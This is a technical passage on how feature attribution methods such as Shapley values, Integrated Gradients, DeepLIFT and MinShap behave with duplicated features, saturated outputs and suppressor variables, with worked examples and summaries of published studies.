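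Under marginal replacement, dilution depends on how the model weights the copies. If the model uses only one copy, that copy scores 0.3, but if it spreads its weight evenly over all four, each scores 0.075 again.

The copies' scores still add up to 0.3 here because $z$ and $w$ make separate contributions. When features interact, a copy can also change the total. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives how the scores change when a dataset with features $A$ and $B$ gains an exact copy of $B$. For an AND of two fair bits, its formulas give $A$ and $B$ 0.375 each when both bits are true. After the copy is added, $A$ scores 0.417 and the two copies of $B$ score 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The predictions haven't changed, but $A$ now ranks well above either copy of $B$. Kumar and colleagues point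 out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore disagree only because one of them counted a redundant column as a separate feature.

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give an example in which Shapley values measure predictive information instead of a model's output. The target is true when $f_1$ is true and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is true. The Shapley values are 0.65 bits for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three more copies of $f_1$ lowers the score of each of the four identical features to 0.15 and raises $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18. This could seriously mislead a biologist who suspects that a particular mechanism causes a disease and measures many proteins connected with it, because every extra protein lowers the scores of the others.

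### Two copies that differ slightly

In practice, copies rarely match exactly. Suppose a model outputs the maximum of two sensor readings, 1 and 0.9, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) because the first reading is higher all along the straight path from the baseline. If the second reading rises to 1.1, the scores become (0, 1.1). The Shapley values are (0.55, 0.45) before the change and (0.5, 0.6) after it.

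This mirrors the behaviour of the minimum, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - \min(x_1, x_2)$ and, under both methods, the scores for a sum or difference of functions are the sum or difference of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on the minimum and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". For the maximum, Integrated Gradients credits only the sensor that sets the output, while the Shapley value also credits the other sensor because it could nearly replace the first. If random noise decides which sensor reads higher, the Integrated Gradients scores may average to an even split over many rows, even though one sensor gets all the credit in each row.

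When the two features are exact copies, their maximum has no defined slope anywhere on the path, so the scores depend on how the software handles ties. The smooth version, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, avoids this problem, and the copies receive equal credit.

### Which copy a trained model uses

So far the model has been fixed, and any arbitrariness has come from the attribution method. Training can also be arbitrary. An attribution may correctly show that a model uses $x_1$ even though another training run would have produced a model that uses $x_2$.

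When gradient descent trains a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ on two exact copies of a feature, both weights move by the same amount at each step because the copies always have the same value. The gap between the weights therefore never changes. Training that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and training that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both models predict perfectly, and their attribution scores differ only because of the random starting point. A penalty on squared weights would gradually close the gap.

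Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), so how the weight is split between the copies depends on the fitting procedure. A common procedure starts with all weights at zero and updates them one at a time. It gives the whole weight to whichever copy it reaches first, so column order can determine the result.

The choice is less arbitrary when one copy is easier to use. Suppose $x_2$ records the same bit at twice the scale, so $x_2 = 2z$. Gradient descent from zero then ends with $x_1$ contributing 0.2 of the output and $x_2$ contributing 0.8. Lasso uses only $x_2$, because a larger feature needs a smaller weight. Every training run that started from zero would give the same results, so consistent scores across runs do not show that the other copy lacks information. It can also be hard to predict which feature will be easier for a network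 to use, as with the AttributionLab network that used only the edge shapes.

Gradient boosting can also favour one copy of a feature. It adds decision trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors that the earlier trees left. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that if the first tree uses one of two correlated features, the remaining errors slightly favour that feature in later trees. They tested this on 50 features in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. They compared a single model of about 15,000 trees with importance scores averaged over independently trained models that had about as many trees in total. The importance rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.938 for the single model and 0.977 for the averaged scores.

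Correlated features explain only part of that difference. Even with uncorrelated features, the figures were 0.955 and 0.973, and the single large model also predicted less accurately. In a more direct second experiment, Caraker and colleagues combined seven random draws of the data with seven training seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. When they explained the best of several tuned models, as is usual, the training seed accounted for 41% of the variance in the scores and the data for 38%. When they averaged scores, the training seed's share fell to 16%.

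In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and measured how often two models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders. Two nearly redundant features, worst perimeter and worst area, had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. But high correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Mean area and mean concave points had a correlation of 0.82 and swapped in only 2% of comparisons, because one was clearly more important to the models.

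Each run also split the data differently into training and test sets, which inflated the instability. With the split fixed, 102 of the 435 pairs swapped in more than 10% of comparisons, down from 162.

Caraker and colleagues also separated instability caused by the attribution method from instability caused by training. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, with different background data each time, and then ran it on 20 networks trained from different starting points. Repeating the method made 47 of the 435 feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 380 unstable. Worst perimeter and worst area never swapped order across repeated runs on the same network, but they swapped in 40% of comparisons between networks. This design is useful for any test with copies because it shows whether a better attribution method could help.

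The effect depends on the type of model. Lasso with a light penalty can keep two imperfectly correlated features if the target depends on both, so Caraker and colleagues overstate when they say it keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group. For boosting, they derive that the favoured feature is used $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as the others in its group, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but the ratios they measured ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. They also argue that random forests spread credit more evenly because each tree is trained independently.

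Changing the seed does not always reveal the problem. XGBoost, a boosting library, gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds when Caraker and colleagues turned off its random sampling of rows and columns. When features are exact copies, a model trained without that sampling may use whichever column comes first. A tester should therefore also reorder the columns and retrain.

### Rules for dividing the credit

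Caraker and colleagues prove that if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can match both models, stay the same for both and avoid ties, because a fixed ranking without ties must contradict one of them. Scores averaged over many models may not match any particular model, and can be split evenly between two copies of a feature even if every model uses only one. Averaging is reasonable for someone studying the training procedure or the data, but a bank customer refused by a particular model needs an explanation of that model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that they chose equal sharing as a target, and that giving all the credit to the copy a model uses is also legitimate.

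Two small tasks show how several proposed rules differ. The first is the weighted sum $0.6z + 0.4w$ with four copies of $z$. The second is an XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with one extra copy of $x_2$. In the first four rows of the table, $v(S)$ is the reduction in squared error that the best possible model achieves with the features in $S$. The last row shows attributions for a model that uses only one copy.

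| Rule | Sum: each copy of $z$ | Sum: $w$ | XOR: $x_1$ | XOR: each copy of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the credit (Shapley value) | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Give every copy full credit (largest contribution) | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Credit only what is irreplaceable (refit removal) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Credit only what is irreplaceable (MinShap) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
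| Credit what the model uses (permutation importance) | 0.18 if used, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 if used, otherwise 0 |

Sharing credit among copies works when the scores need to add up to a total, but it ranks features poorly because the ranking depends on how many times each signal happens to appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant, asymmetric Shapley values, that always adds a cause before its effects. If $x_2$ is known to be a copy made from $x_1$, then $x_1$ gets all the credit and the scores of other features don't change. This requires knowing which copy came first, which the data alone can't show.

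The rule of Catav and colleagues gives every copy full credit. It takes a feature's largest contribution to any set of other features:

$$a_i = \max_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The rule follows from three requirements. First, a feature must score at least as much as refit removal gives it. Second, deleting other features from the dataset must never raise its score, because an extra feature can reveal a useful combination but can't undo usefulness already shown. Third, the scores must be the smallest that meet the first two requirements. Adding exact copies then leaves every existing score unchanged. The rule also credits all three useful inputs in the XOR task, so it suits the all-relevant problem well.

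Catav and colleagues tested the rule on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients. They added three copies of the top-ranked gene and compared the rankings before and after. The top three genes stayed the same under their rule, but under the Shapley value the copied gene dropped and the third-place gene rose to first. Their rule also ranked genes already linked to breast cancer higher than the Shapley value did. But scoring each gene by itself did just as well at most of the ranking depths they checked and was even less affected by copies. The data probably contained few strong interactions, so the experiment barely tested the rule's main advantage over single-gene scores.

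Under full credit, the scores can't be read as shares of the target's information. In the example with $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the rule gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 bits, which add up to 1.25, but the target contains only 0.95 bits. When the values are estimated, taking the largest of many noisy contributions can also raise the score of a noise input. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects the first requirement because that requirement forces the rule to credit a feature that only helps to remove noise from another.

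Refit removal shows which measurement a hospital could stop taking without losing accuracy. A score of zero is right for each copy only if the hospital drops one measurement at a time. Dropping every feature with a zero score would remove all the copies and lose the signal. The safe procedure is to drop one feature, recalculate the scores and then decide about the next.

Crediting only the features a model uses is the right rule for debugging the model, explaining a refused loan or predicting what happens if a sensor fails. Under this rule, an unused copy of a feature correctly gets zero, but a scientist studying a disease would be wrong to conclude from that zero that the feature is unrelated to the disease. Catav and colleagues limit their own rule to scientific questions for this reason.

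### MinShap and the smallest contribution

MinShap, the method of Zheng and Raskutti, takes the smallest contribution instead of the largest:

$$a_i = \min_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

MinShap gives each copy a score of zero because a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the other copy. In the chain from $X_1$ through $X_2$ and $X_3$ to the target, the Shapley value credits all three features, but the MinShap scores are 0, 0 and 1 because only $X_3$ adds something to every set of the other features.

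Null monotonicity requires that a feature useless in one set stay useless in any larger set. Under this condition, MinShap and refit removal give zero to exactly the same features. XOR violates the condition, and in such cases MinShap can give zero to a feature that nothing else can replace, such as $x_1$ in the XOR task.

Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from two assumptions about the system that produced the data. The target must not influence any feature, and independence in the data must come from the causal structure, not from effects that happen to cancel. XOR breaks the second assumption. The condition can also fail when both assumptions hold but an important cause is missing from the data. Suppose the target equals an unrecorded signal, $x_2$ is that signal plus noise, and $x_1$ is the noise. MinShap gives $x_1$ zero because $x_1$ alone has no information about the target.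 But $x_2 - x_1$ equals the target exactly, and no model can recover it without $x_1$.

Since MinShap and refit removal should agree on which features are redundant, the case for MinShap depends on how well it works with limited data. Zheng and Raskutti compared them on four simulated tasks with 20 features and 3,000 rows. They measured stability as the average overlap between the sets of features selected in different simulations, where 1 means identical sets. With boosted trees, MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and refit removal scored between 0.67 and 0.74. Much of that advantage disappeared when they repeated refit removal on random halves of the data and kept only the features it selected at least 80% of the time. Refit removal's stability then ranged from 0.72 to 1.00, but it took much longer than MinShap.

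MinShap did worse with small samples and with many relevant features. It can reject a useful feature because of a single low estimate, so sampling more orders reduces false discoveries but can make it miss more useful features. Zheng and Raskutti suggest requiring a clear contribution in most orders rather than all.

None of the four tasks contained exact copies, which pose a more basic problem for the method because it gives both copies a score of zero. Someone who keeps only features with positive scores therefore drops both. Zheng and Raskutti assume there is only one smallest sufficient set, but a task with copies has at least two.

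### Scoring copies as a group

Many of these disagreements disappear if the tester treats all the copies as one feature. In the task with four models, the group $\{x_1, x_2\}$ has a Shapley value of 0.5 for every model, under both marginal and conditional replacement. Setting both copies to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 in every model, and a model refit without either copy has no input that carries information about $z$. In the weighted sum, the group of copies scores 0.3 and $w$ scores 0.2, however many copies there are.

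Forming the group before calculating the scores matters because adding up individual scores afterwards can give a different answer when features interact. In the AND example, the conditional Shapley values of the two copies of $B$ added up to 0.333. If the copies enter the calculation as one feature, the group scores 0.375, the same as $A$.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total with a warning that the order within the group is unstable. In their simulations with a correlation of 0.9, features in the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons, against less than 2% for features in different groups. They also report that averaging over more models eventually settled the order of worst perimeter and worst area, which swapped in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models but in none between averages of 50. The result for averages of 50 is weak evidence, because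 they had only 50 models to draw from, so there was probably just one possible average.

A group score can't show which feature in the group a model uses. If an auditor groups a protected attribute with a close proxy, the total is the same whether the model uses the attribute, the proxy or both. The auditor still has to change the two features separately, and then together in case the model can use either one in place of the other.

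A tester knows the redundant groups in a planted task but has to find them in real data. Caraker and colleagues start by grouping features whose correlations exceed 0.5 in absolute value. That threshold can combine features with different roles, such as mean area and mean concave points. It can also miss redundancy that involves more than two features. If $x_3$ is the XOR of two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, every pair has zero correlation, yet any two of the features determine the third. Training a flexible model to predict each feature from all the others would reveal this redundancy.

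## Testing saturated outputs

Even when the data contain no copies, a change to a decisive feature can leave the output where it was, because the output has already levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the simplest example:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0, the output has changed by 1, and only $x$ could have caused the change. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope along the path by the distance from the baseline. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

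Many functions level off more gradually. At $x = 1$, the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ has risen 0.993 above its baseline, but its gradient is only 0.034. If a trained model also had a slope of 0.05 on a noise input with the value 1, gradient times input would rank the noise input above the feature that produced nearly all of the output.

Single-feature removal works for both functions because setting $x$ to 0 reverses the entire increase in output. It fails when another input keeps the output at its maximum.

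### Two inputs under one cap

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network that computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. At (1,1) both gradients are zero, and removing either input leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough to reach it. With the baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½, since both contribute equally as the output rises to 1 over the first half of the path. The Shapley values are also ½ each.

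Path methods therefore restore the missing credit, but they don't reveal that either input would have been enough. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give three quite different functions the same scores at (1,1):

| Function | What an output of 1 requires | Integrated Gradients and Shapley value | Single-feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | Both, each supplying half | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
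| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | Either input | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
| $x_1 x_2$ | Both, neither useful alone | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

Removing one input halves the output only for the average, though someone who saw only (½, ½) might expect this of all three functions. Running single-feature removal as well distinguishes them.

The redundancy here is in the function and not necessarily in the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair bits, a model refit without $x_1$ cannot determine the output when $x_2$ is 0, so its squared error rises by 0.125. The error would not rise if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were exact copies.

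LIME can give either answer, depending on how it weights altered inputs. With equal weights, its linear fit to the capped function gives (½, ½). If each removed feature divides an input's weight by ten, the scores fall to 0.09 each, because the fit then depends mostly on inputs where the output is still 1. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to leave the flat region.

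### Saturation by design

A tester who sets a network's weights by hand can increase the saturation while keeping the task the same. Hao (2020) did this in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* with LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One network detects whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, possibly with other letters in between. It keeps counts in its memory that increase in steps of $\tanh(u)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Raising $u$ saturates the network without changing its answers.

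In the string *accb*, only the *a* and the *b* matter. At $u = 8$, gradient times input gave every letter a score of zero. Integrated Gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$. However, its scores looked different at $u = 8$, 16 and 64, even though the steps differ by less than 0.001. Hao concludes that nearly identical networks can get different explanations in practice.

The networks are nearly identical on complete strings, but Integrated Gradients also runs them on inputs partway between all zeros and the real letters. A tenth of the way along this path, a letter's step is $\tanh(0.8)$, or 0.66, in the first network and 1.00 in the last. This difference probably explains why the scores differ, and tests on real strings would not reveal it.

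A second network reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. It multiplies a signal by a very large constant before applying tanh, so the result is almost a step function of the signal. The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all assigned zero to every bracket. With the exact integral, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. They therefore can't all be zero when those values differ, so the numerical sum presumably had no sample points on the steep part of the curve.

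Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the matching bracket in that network but failed on a simpler one, which checks whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. After an opening stretch such as *aabb*, the network's counter is back at zero. The method passes credit back in proportion to each unit's value, so no credit gets past the counter and the whole stretch scores zero. Hao varied how saturated the network's gates were, which control what enters and leaves its memory. With the least saturated gates, the counter ended slightly off zero, and only 0.2% of 1,000 test strings had a stretch that scored zero. With the most saturated gates, 99.8% did, so the explanations got worse even though the network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%.

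### Confident predictions and the choice of output

Raskutti and colleagues also found nearly blank maps in a trained network. They took ten images of a handwritten 0 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, choosing the five that a small pretrained network classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently. On the confident five, the gradient and gradient times input nearly vanished, which they attribute to saturation in the final layer. The gradient maps therefore failed on the predictions for which a user would expect the clearest evidence. Integrated Gradients still produced visible maps with only ten steps, but nobody planted the decisive pixels, so those maps may not be correct. Ten images judged by eye are also weak evidence of how often gradient maps fail this way.

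Some of this saturation can come from the choice of output. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference $z$ between the logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

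As $p$ approaches 1, the factor $p(1-p)$ approaches 0. Suppose $z = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and both inputs are 1, so that $p$ is 0.993. Gradient times input gives (2, 3) for $z$ but (0.013, 0.020) for $p$. Removing one feature at a time also gives (2, 3) for $z$, but for $p$ it gives (0.041, 0.113), which adds up to less than a third of the 0.493 rise from the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (0.197, 0.296) for $p$, which keeps the two-to-three ratio and adds up to the whole rise. If the MNIST maps explained probabilities, switching to logits might have restored some of the lost gradient.

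Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, note that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining logits for this reason. But the logit for one class doesn't reflect the logits for other classes. If stripes lower the logit for "horse" and leave the logit for "zebra" unchanged, they make "zebra" more probable but get zero attribution in an explanation of its logit. A feature that raises every logit equally gets credit even though it changes no probability. Explaining the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its main alternative avoids both problems for that pair of classes.

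Logits can level off as well, and so can the softmax inside an attention layer, so changing the output is only a partial remedy.

### DeepLIFT and its reference input

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces slopes with differences from a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline. For a unit that turns $x$ into $y$, it uses the multiplier

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

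where $\Delta$ is the difference between the value on the actual input and the value on the reference. Multiplying these ratios backwards through the layers gives each input's score in a single pass. In the capped example, the network computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Between the reference (0,0) and the input (1,1), the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1, so the multiplier is ½ even though the slope at (1,1) is 0. Each input gets ½.

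DeepLIFT also handles units whose output is flat until the input passes a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. When $x$ is 10.1, the output is only 0.1, and DeepLIFT attributes 0.1 to $x$. Gradient times input attributes 10.1, because it jumps from 0 to about 10 as $x$ crosses the threshold.

The basic version of DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule, gives all the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley value. It splits the credit for the minimum equally between the two inputs.

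The other weakness is that the scores depend on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" compares two networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), whose outputs are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the two features scores of (1.5, −0.5) in the first network and (2, −1) in the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) in both. Two training runs that arrived at the same function could therefore get different DeepLIFT scores.

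### When the whole path is flat

Integrated Gradients can still miss a saturated input if the baseline is saturated too. With a baseline of (1,0), the path to (1,1) stays in the flat part of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and both inputs score zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents a similar ReLU example as a failure of the method. I'd blame the baseline. The output is the same at both ends of the path, so the zeros are correct, but the comparison is unhelpful. To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

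The attributions also depend on the path. From (0,0), a path that raises $x_1$ first gives (1, 0) for the capped function, and one that raises $x_2$ first gives (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later work found counterexamples to their original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces those claims with four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods, but these results don't determine which baseline to use.

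### Noise from the flat part of the path

In the capped function, every gradient is zero once the output levels off. In large networks this is usually not so. The slope of the output along the path is a sum over all the inputs:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum can be near zero while its terms are large and cancel, and Integrated Gradients adds up each term separately.

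Miglani and colleagues measured the effect on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change. On average, this point was 28% of the way along the path in the network Inception-v3, and 38% and 49% of the way along in two other networks. The scores from the flat part after the split add up to only 10% of the change in output. But their overall size, ignoring signs, was 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part in Inception-v3, and about 1.8 times in the other two networks. The full attribution map also resembled the map from the flat part more than the map from the first part (cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.63 in Inception-v3).

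Their remedy, Left Integrated Gradients, keeps only the part before the split. In all three networks it was less sensitive to small changes in the image and had a better deletion score. The deletion score is weak evidence, given how such scores behave on planted tasks.

Later variants reweight the path instead of cutting it:

- Integrated Decision Gradients, from Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path. It beat Integrated Gradients, Left Integrated Gradients and two other path methods in all twelve comparisons on ImageNet, again using insertion and deletion scores.
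- Path-sampled Integrated Gradients, from Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, averages over baselines spread along the path. With evenly spread baselines, this amounts to weighting each gradient by $\alpha$, its position on the path.
- Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients, from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divides each step's change in output among the inputs, giving larger shares to inputs with larger squared gradients. A temperature $\tau$ sets how even the shares are.

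Three small functions show the drawbacks of the changes. The first column uses the opening example, where the output changes by 1. The others use the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0).

| Method | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1$, with $x_2$ unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Left Integrated Gradients | 0.9 | Undefined | (0.9, 0) |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
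| Path-sampled, even spread | 0.25 | (½, −½) | (½, 0) |
| Entropy-regularized, $\tau = 3$ | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.58, 0.42) |

The middle column shows the main objection to discarding the flat part. The output of $x_1 - x_2$ stays constant along the path because the effects of the two inputs cancel, even though both inputs matter. Walker and colleagues require that points where the output is flat contribute nothing, which removes real conflicts between inputs along with the noise. They also state that their method keeps completeness when the output never decreases, but in the first column it assigns 2 to an output change of 1.

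Path sampling emphasises the end of the path, where a saturated output has little gradient. Kamalov and colleagues prove that path sampling cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third, which reduces the typical size of the noise to 58% of what it was. But the score in the first column falls further, to 25%, so the signal is harder to distinguish from the noise.

The entropy-regularized method always gives every input a positive share, so in the last column an input that the model never uses gets 42% of the credit. Myana and colleagues report that its maps were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, but its scores on insertion and deletion tests were about the same. Evenly spread credit is bound to be stable, and they caution that stability doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

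### Plotting the path and checking the sum

Before trusting Integrated Gradients on a saturated model, a tester can plot the model's output along the path from the baseline to the input, as Miglani and colleagues recommend, and plot the size of the gradients beside it. If the output rises early and then stays flat while the gradients remain large, much of the attribution map may come from the flat part, and comparing the map with one from Left Integrated Gradients will show how much. If the output is flat along the whole path, the gradients distinguish a saturated baseline, where they are near zero, from inputs whose effects cancel out.

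The tester should also add up the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest increasing the number of steps until the two agree to within about 5%. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the change is 0.993, their approximation gives 0.766 with ten steps and 0.944 with fifty. Steeper rises need more steps, or steps concentrated where the plot is steep. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network. The scores for Hao's bracket network would have failed this check, since they added up to zero.

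Attribution scores can add up to the correct total even when the individual scores are wrong. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the scores (½, ½), (1, 0) and (5, −4) all add up to 1, and noise that cancels across pixels leaves the total unchanged. The tester still needs to remove features one at a time to find out whether either input is enough on its own.

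## Testing for credit given to irrelevant inputs

Attribution scores of (5, −4) for two interchangeable inputs are wrong by any standard. Credit for an input that seems irrelevant is harder to judge, because the score may correctly measure something other than what the reader has in mind. This can happen with a suppressor, which only cancels noise in another input; an input that a particular prediction doesn't depend on; or an input that adds the same amount to every class score.

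### An input that only cancels noise

Suppose the target is a signal $s$. One sensor records the signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second records the noise alone, $x_2 = d$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly and gives both inputs weights of the same size, although $x_2$ by itself carries no information about $s$. If the second sensor recorded $d/2$, the exact model would be $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the suppressor $x_2$ would have twice the weight of the informative input $x_1$.

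To make this a planted task, let $s$ and $d$ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. A model that sees only $x_1$ can reach at most 75% accuracy, because $x_1$ is 0 in half the rows, and in those rows both target values are equally likely. Adding $x_2$ raises the maximum to 100%. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on two rows where the output is 1, using (0,0) as the baseline for methods that need one.

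| Method | $x = (2, 1)$, from $s = 1, d = 1$ | $x = (0, -1)$, from $s = 1, d = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, single-feature removal | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, baseline or marginal replacement | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

In the last column, several methods give all the credit to $x_2$, the input that is independent of the target, because $x_1$ equals its baseline value and the whole change in output comes through $x_2$. Conditional replacement splits the credit because neither value alone shifts the expected output, but the two together determine the output. The dataset methods also credit the suppressor. In squared error, permutation importance is 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, and refit removal gives 1 and 0.5.

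Under the five senses of irrelevance, a suppressor has the same profile as an XOR input, so the statistical association property rejects both.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that more than a dozen methods give in a more general version of this task. The target is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the target plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the second is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. The two noises have correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

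$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ only scales the weights. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Its weight is zero only when $c = 0$, because then the features share no noise to cancel.

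| Method | Credits $x_2$? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Yes | The scores follow the weights |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | The score is the weight times the distance from the baseline |
| Permutation importance | Yes | Shuffling $x_2$ stops it cancelling the noise |
| Shapley value, marginal replacement | Yes | The score is $w_2x_2$ |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | Yes | $x_2$ corrects the estimate made from $x_1$ |
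| Nearest input with the opposite answer | Yes | Reaching it means changing both inputs |
| Pattern method | No | $x_2$ has zero covariance with the output |
| M-plot and FIRM | No | The average output is the same at every value of $x_2$ |
| Shapley value of $R^2$, one fixed model | No | $x_2$ has zero correlation with the target |

The pattern method replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the coin task, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. An M-plot shows the model's average output among rows that share a value of one feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. The last method in the table divides up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains. If the tester refits the model for each subset of features, this method does credit $x_2$, because the weight on $x_1$ changes when the subset includes $x_2$.

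Wilming and colleagues mistakenly include squared inputs in their Integrated Gradients formula for a linear model, but their conclusion holds whenever $x_2$ differs from its baseline.

Wilming and colleagues say that the methods that pass do so because they use the training data's statistics. That can't be the whole explanation, because conditional replacement also uses those statistics and still credits $x_2$. The successful methods all relate each input to the output or the target separately, so they would give both inputs of an XOR a score of zero. A tester who relied on the suppressor task alone could choose a method that misses every decisive input on the XOR task.

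### Faithfulness scores that reward this credit

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that removing a suppressor also lowers performance, so a method that credits it appears faithful on faithfulness scores such as deletion scores and ROAR.

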